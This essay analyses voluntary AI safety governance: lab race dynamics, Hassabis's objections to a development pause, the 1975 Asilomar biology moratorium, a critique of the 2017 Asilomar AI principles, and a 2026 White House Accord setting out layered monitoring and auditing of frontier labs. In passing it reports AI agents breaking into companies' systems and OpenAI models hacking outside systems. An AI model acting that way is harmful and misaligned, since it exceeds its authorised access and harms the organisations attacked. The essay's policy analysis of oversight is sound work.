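Five of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index did not exist in 2017, and hardly anyone came to Asilomar from China. A few absentees can make a large difference in a stag hunt, where being careful is worthwhile only if everyone else is careful too. Suppose a lab trusts four of its rivals completely, but the fifth has signed nothing and is as likely as not to cut corners. The chance that all five are careful is 50%, so the lab should cut corners too.

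### Hassabis's objections

Hassabis refused to sign FLI's March 2023 pause letter. He told his biographer that only the people who signed would have stopped, and that a useful pause would need the whole world, including China. He also asked who would have monitored the pause.

Hassabis also thought that a pause could make things worse. If labs stopped for ten years while chips kept improving, a programmer in a garage might have the computing power of today's data centres. He had some hope in 2023 because there were only a few leading developers and they all knew each other. After a long moratorium, he thought, the world would depend on "random actors".

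His objection about monitoring is sound and describes the prisoner's dilemma well, because a pause that binds only its signatories rewards everyone else. His argument about better chips is weaker. FLI had asked for six months, and chips do not improve enough in that time to fit a data centre's computing power in a garage. A longer pause could also cover the largest chips and data centres. But if a pause did multiply the number of developers, the model suggests that the race afterwards would usually be more dangerous.

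Hassabis also stressed how little anyone knew about the size of the risk or when it would arrive. That is a good reason to be wary of fixing bright lines early, since they may be in the wrong place. FLI's letter drew its line at GPT-4, and hundreds of millions of people now use more powerful models. But developers can draw provisional lines and revise them. Google DeepMind's own safety framework sets thresholds in advance, so the company evidently thinks a provisional line is better than none.

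By July 2026 Hassabis was calling for a global watchdog, led by the United States, that would test frontier models. Axios reports that he expected companies to see being tested as a mark of prestige. The watchdog would answer his own question about monitoring. It would also reward labs that accept inspection, instead of only punishing those that cheat.

### Why biologists obeyed in 1975

The standard example of scientists successfully restraining themselves comes from the same conference grounds. Blue and Hogan trace it to 1972, when the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues proposed putting genetic material from a monkey virus into a virus that infects *E. coli*, a bacterium found in the human gut. Other scientists worried about the hazards, and in 1974 a committee that Berg chaired called for a halt to experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different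 organisms. This led to the first voluntary moratorium in molecular biology.

In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar to agree on how to lift the moratorium. They recommended physical and biological barriers to contain the new organisms. The following year the National Institutes of Health, which funds much American medical research, turned these recommendations into guidelines for its grants. Biologists who ignored them could lose their funding.

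The biologists also had more reason to agree, because they had already stopped their work and needed rules before they could resume it. The AI researchers had not stopped, and could continue whether or not they agreed on anything useful. FLI did not ask for a pause until six years later.

In other ways the biologists had an easier task. Berg credited their success to a focus on plausible risks that technical experts could deal with, whereas nobody in 2017 knew how to contain a superintelligence. Most of the biologists also worked with public money. When veterans of the 1975 meeting gathered again in 2000, they concluded that its approach no longer suited new technologies, partly because commerce had created conflicts of interest. Berg warned in 2008 that "it will simply be too late" once corporate scientists begin to dominate a field.

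By Berg's standard, it was probably already too late for AI in 2017, when Google and Facebook employed many of the leading researchers. Frontier labs now raise billions of dollars from private investors, so a government cannot restrain them by withholding grants. It has other means of pressure, including export controls, government contracts and the supply of advanced chips.

### Blue and Hogan's critique

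Blue and Hogan think FLI copied the faults of the 1975 meeting but not its main strength, which was that publicly funded scientists led it. They argue that the Asilomar AI process promoted longtermism (the view that protecting people in the distant future should be a priority), shut out the public, and strengthened the industry's control over its own regulation.

The charge about the public is the strongest. FLI chose who came. Blue and Hogan name prominent critics of the industry who neither attended nor signed, including Timnit Gebru, Joy Buolamwini and Meredith Whittaker. These researchers had studied how AI harms people who already face discrimination. Their absence may help explain why the principles do not mention fairness.

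The charge about longtermism is less convincing. Only five of the 23 principles are grouped under longer-term issues, and others cover privacy, legal responsibility and the sharing of wealth. At least some of the dangers that worried FLI were also closer than Blue and Hogan thought. They called those dangers abstract and largely unknown, but two years later AI agents were breaking into real companies' systems.

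On industry control, they say much of the conference was about the permissibility of innovation, ways around regulation and the inevitability of superintelligence. But the session on law that they quote asked how to make laws and treaties "more fair, ethical, and efficient", not how to avoid them. Their broader point still holds. Many of the people who approved the principles stood to profit from AI, and the text contained no penalties.

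A more representative meeting would have had a better claim to speak for humanity, but it might not have produced firmer rules. Under the 90% threshold, adding more groups would have given more people a chance to block each proposal. Blue and Hogan also want regulators with the power to halt harmful uses of AI, which would do more to bind companies than inviting more groups to the meeting.

### The White House Accord of September 2026

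On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Musk, who signed for xAI, had also signed the Puerto Rico letter. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

1. A company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure that they do not break into other systems.
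2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

The Accord had no dates at first, but on 3 December the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance.

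This is a great improvement on principle 5. Anyone can tell who must act, what they must do and by when, and an outsider is supposed to check the results. But each company hires its own auditor, and there is no deadline for finishing or publishing an audit. Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese labs did not sign.

The Accord also sets no penalty for breaking it. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, an internal team that finds problems is of little use unless someone can make the executives listen. The board committee is meant to do this but has not yet shown that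 it can.

The companies may still expect consequences if they break their promises. The same administration froze Anthropic's models in June. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that in October the administration's task force told labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". A voluntary promise to a government with that much power is much stronger than a promise to a conference. But its strength depends on the government's willingness to enforce it, and Trump has resisted calls for new safety rules.

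### Can soft law prepare binding law?

Defenders of voluntary texts reply that these were never meant to be enough on their own. Governments take years to pass laws, and companies can try out a rule in the meantime so that legislators learn what works. The 2023 White House commitments were to last until regulations on the same subjects came into force. The Accord acknowledges that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense. Voluntary promises can also outlast a change of government. President Biden's executive order on AI was revoked, but Wang and colleagues point out that nobody undid the commitments companies had made to him.

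The history of the labs' safety frameworks is the best evidence for this reply. The frameworks began as voluntary documents in 2023, and two years later California's SB 53 allowed fines for a large developer that violates its own framework. The biologists' 1975 recommendations gained force faster, within about a year.

Soft law can also delay binding law by giving politicians a reason to do nothing. Basu reports that Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" and treated the matter as settled. If Sacks's view prevails, the Accord will have made regulation less likely, as critics of voluntary principles fear.

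Whether a voluntary text leads to a law depends mostly on politics, but its wording matters too. A legislature could copy the Accord's requirement for an outside auditor almost word for word. To do the same with principle 5, it would first have to write the safety standards.
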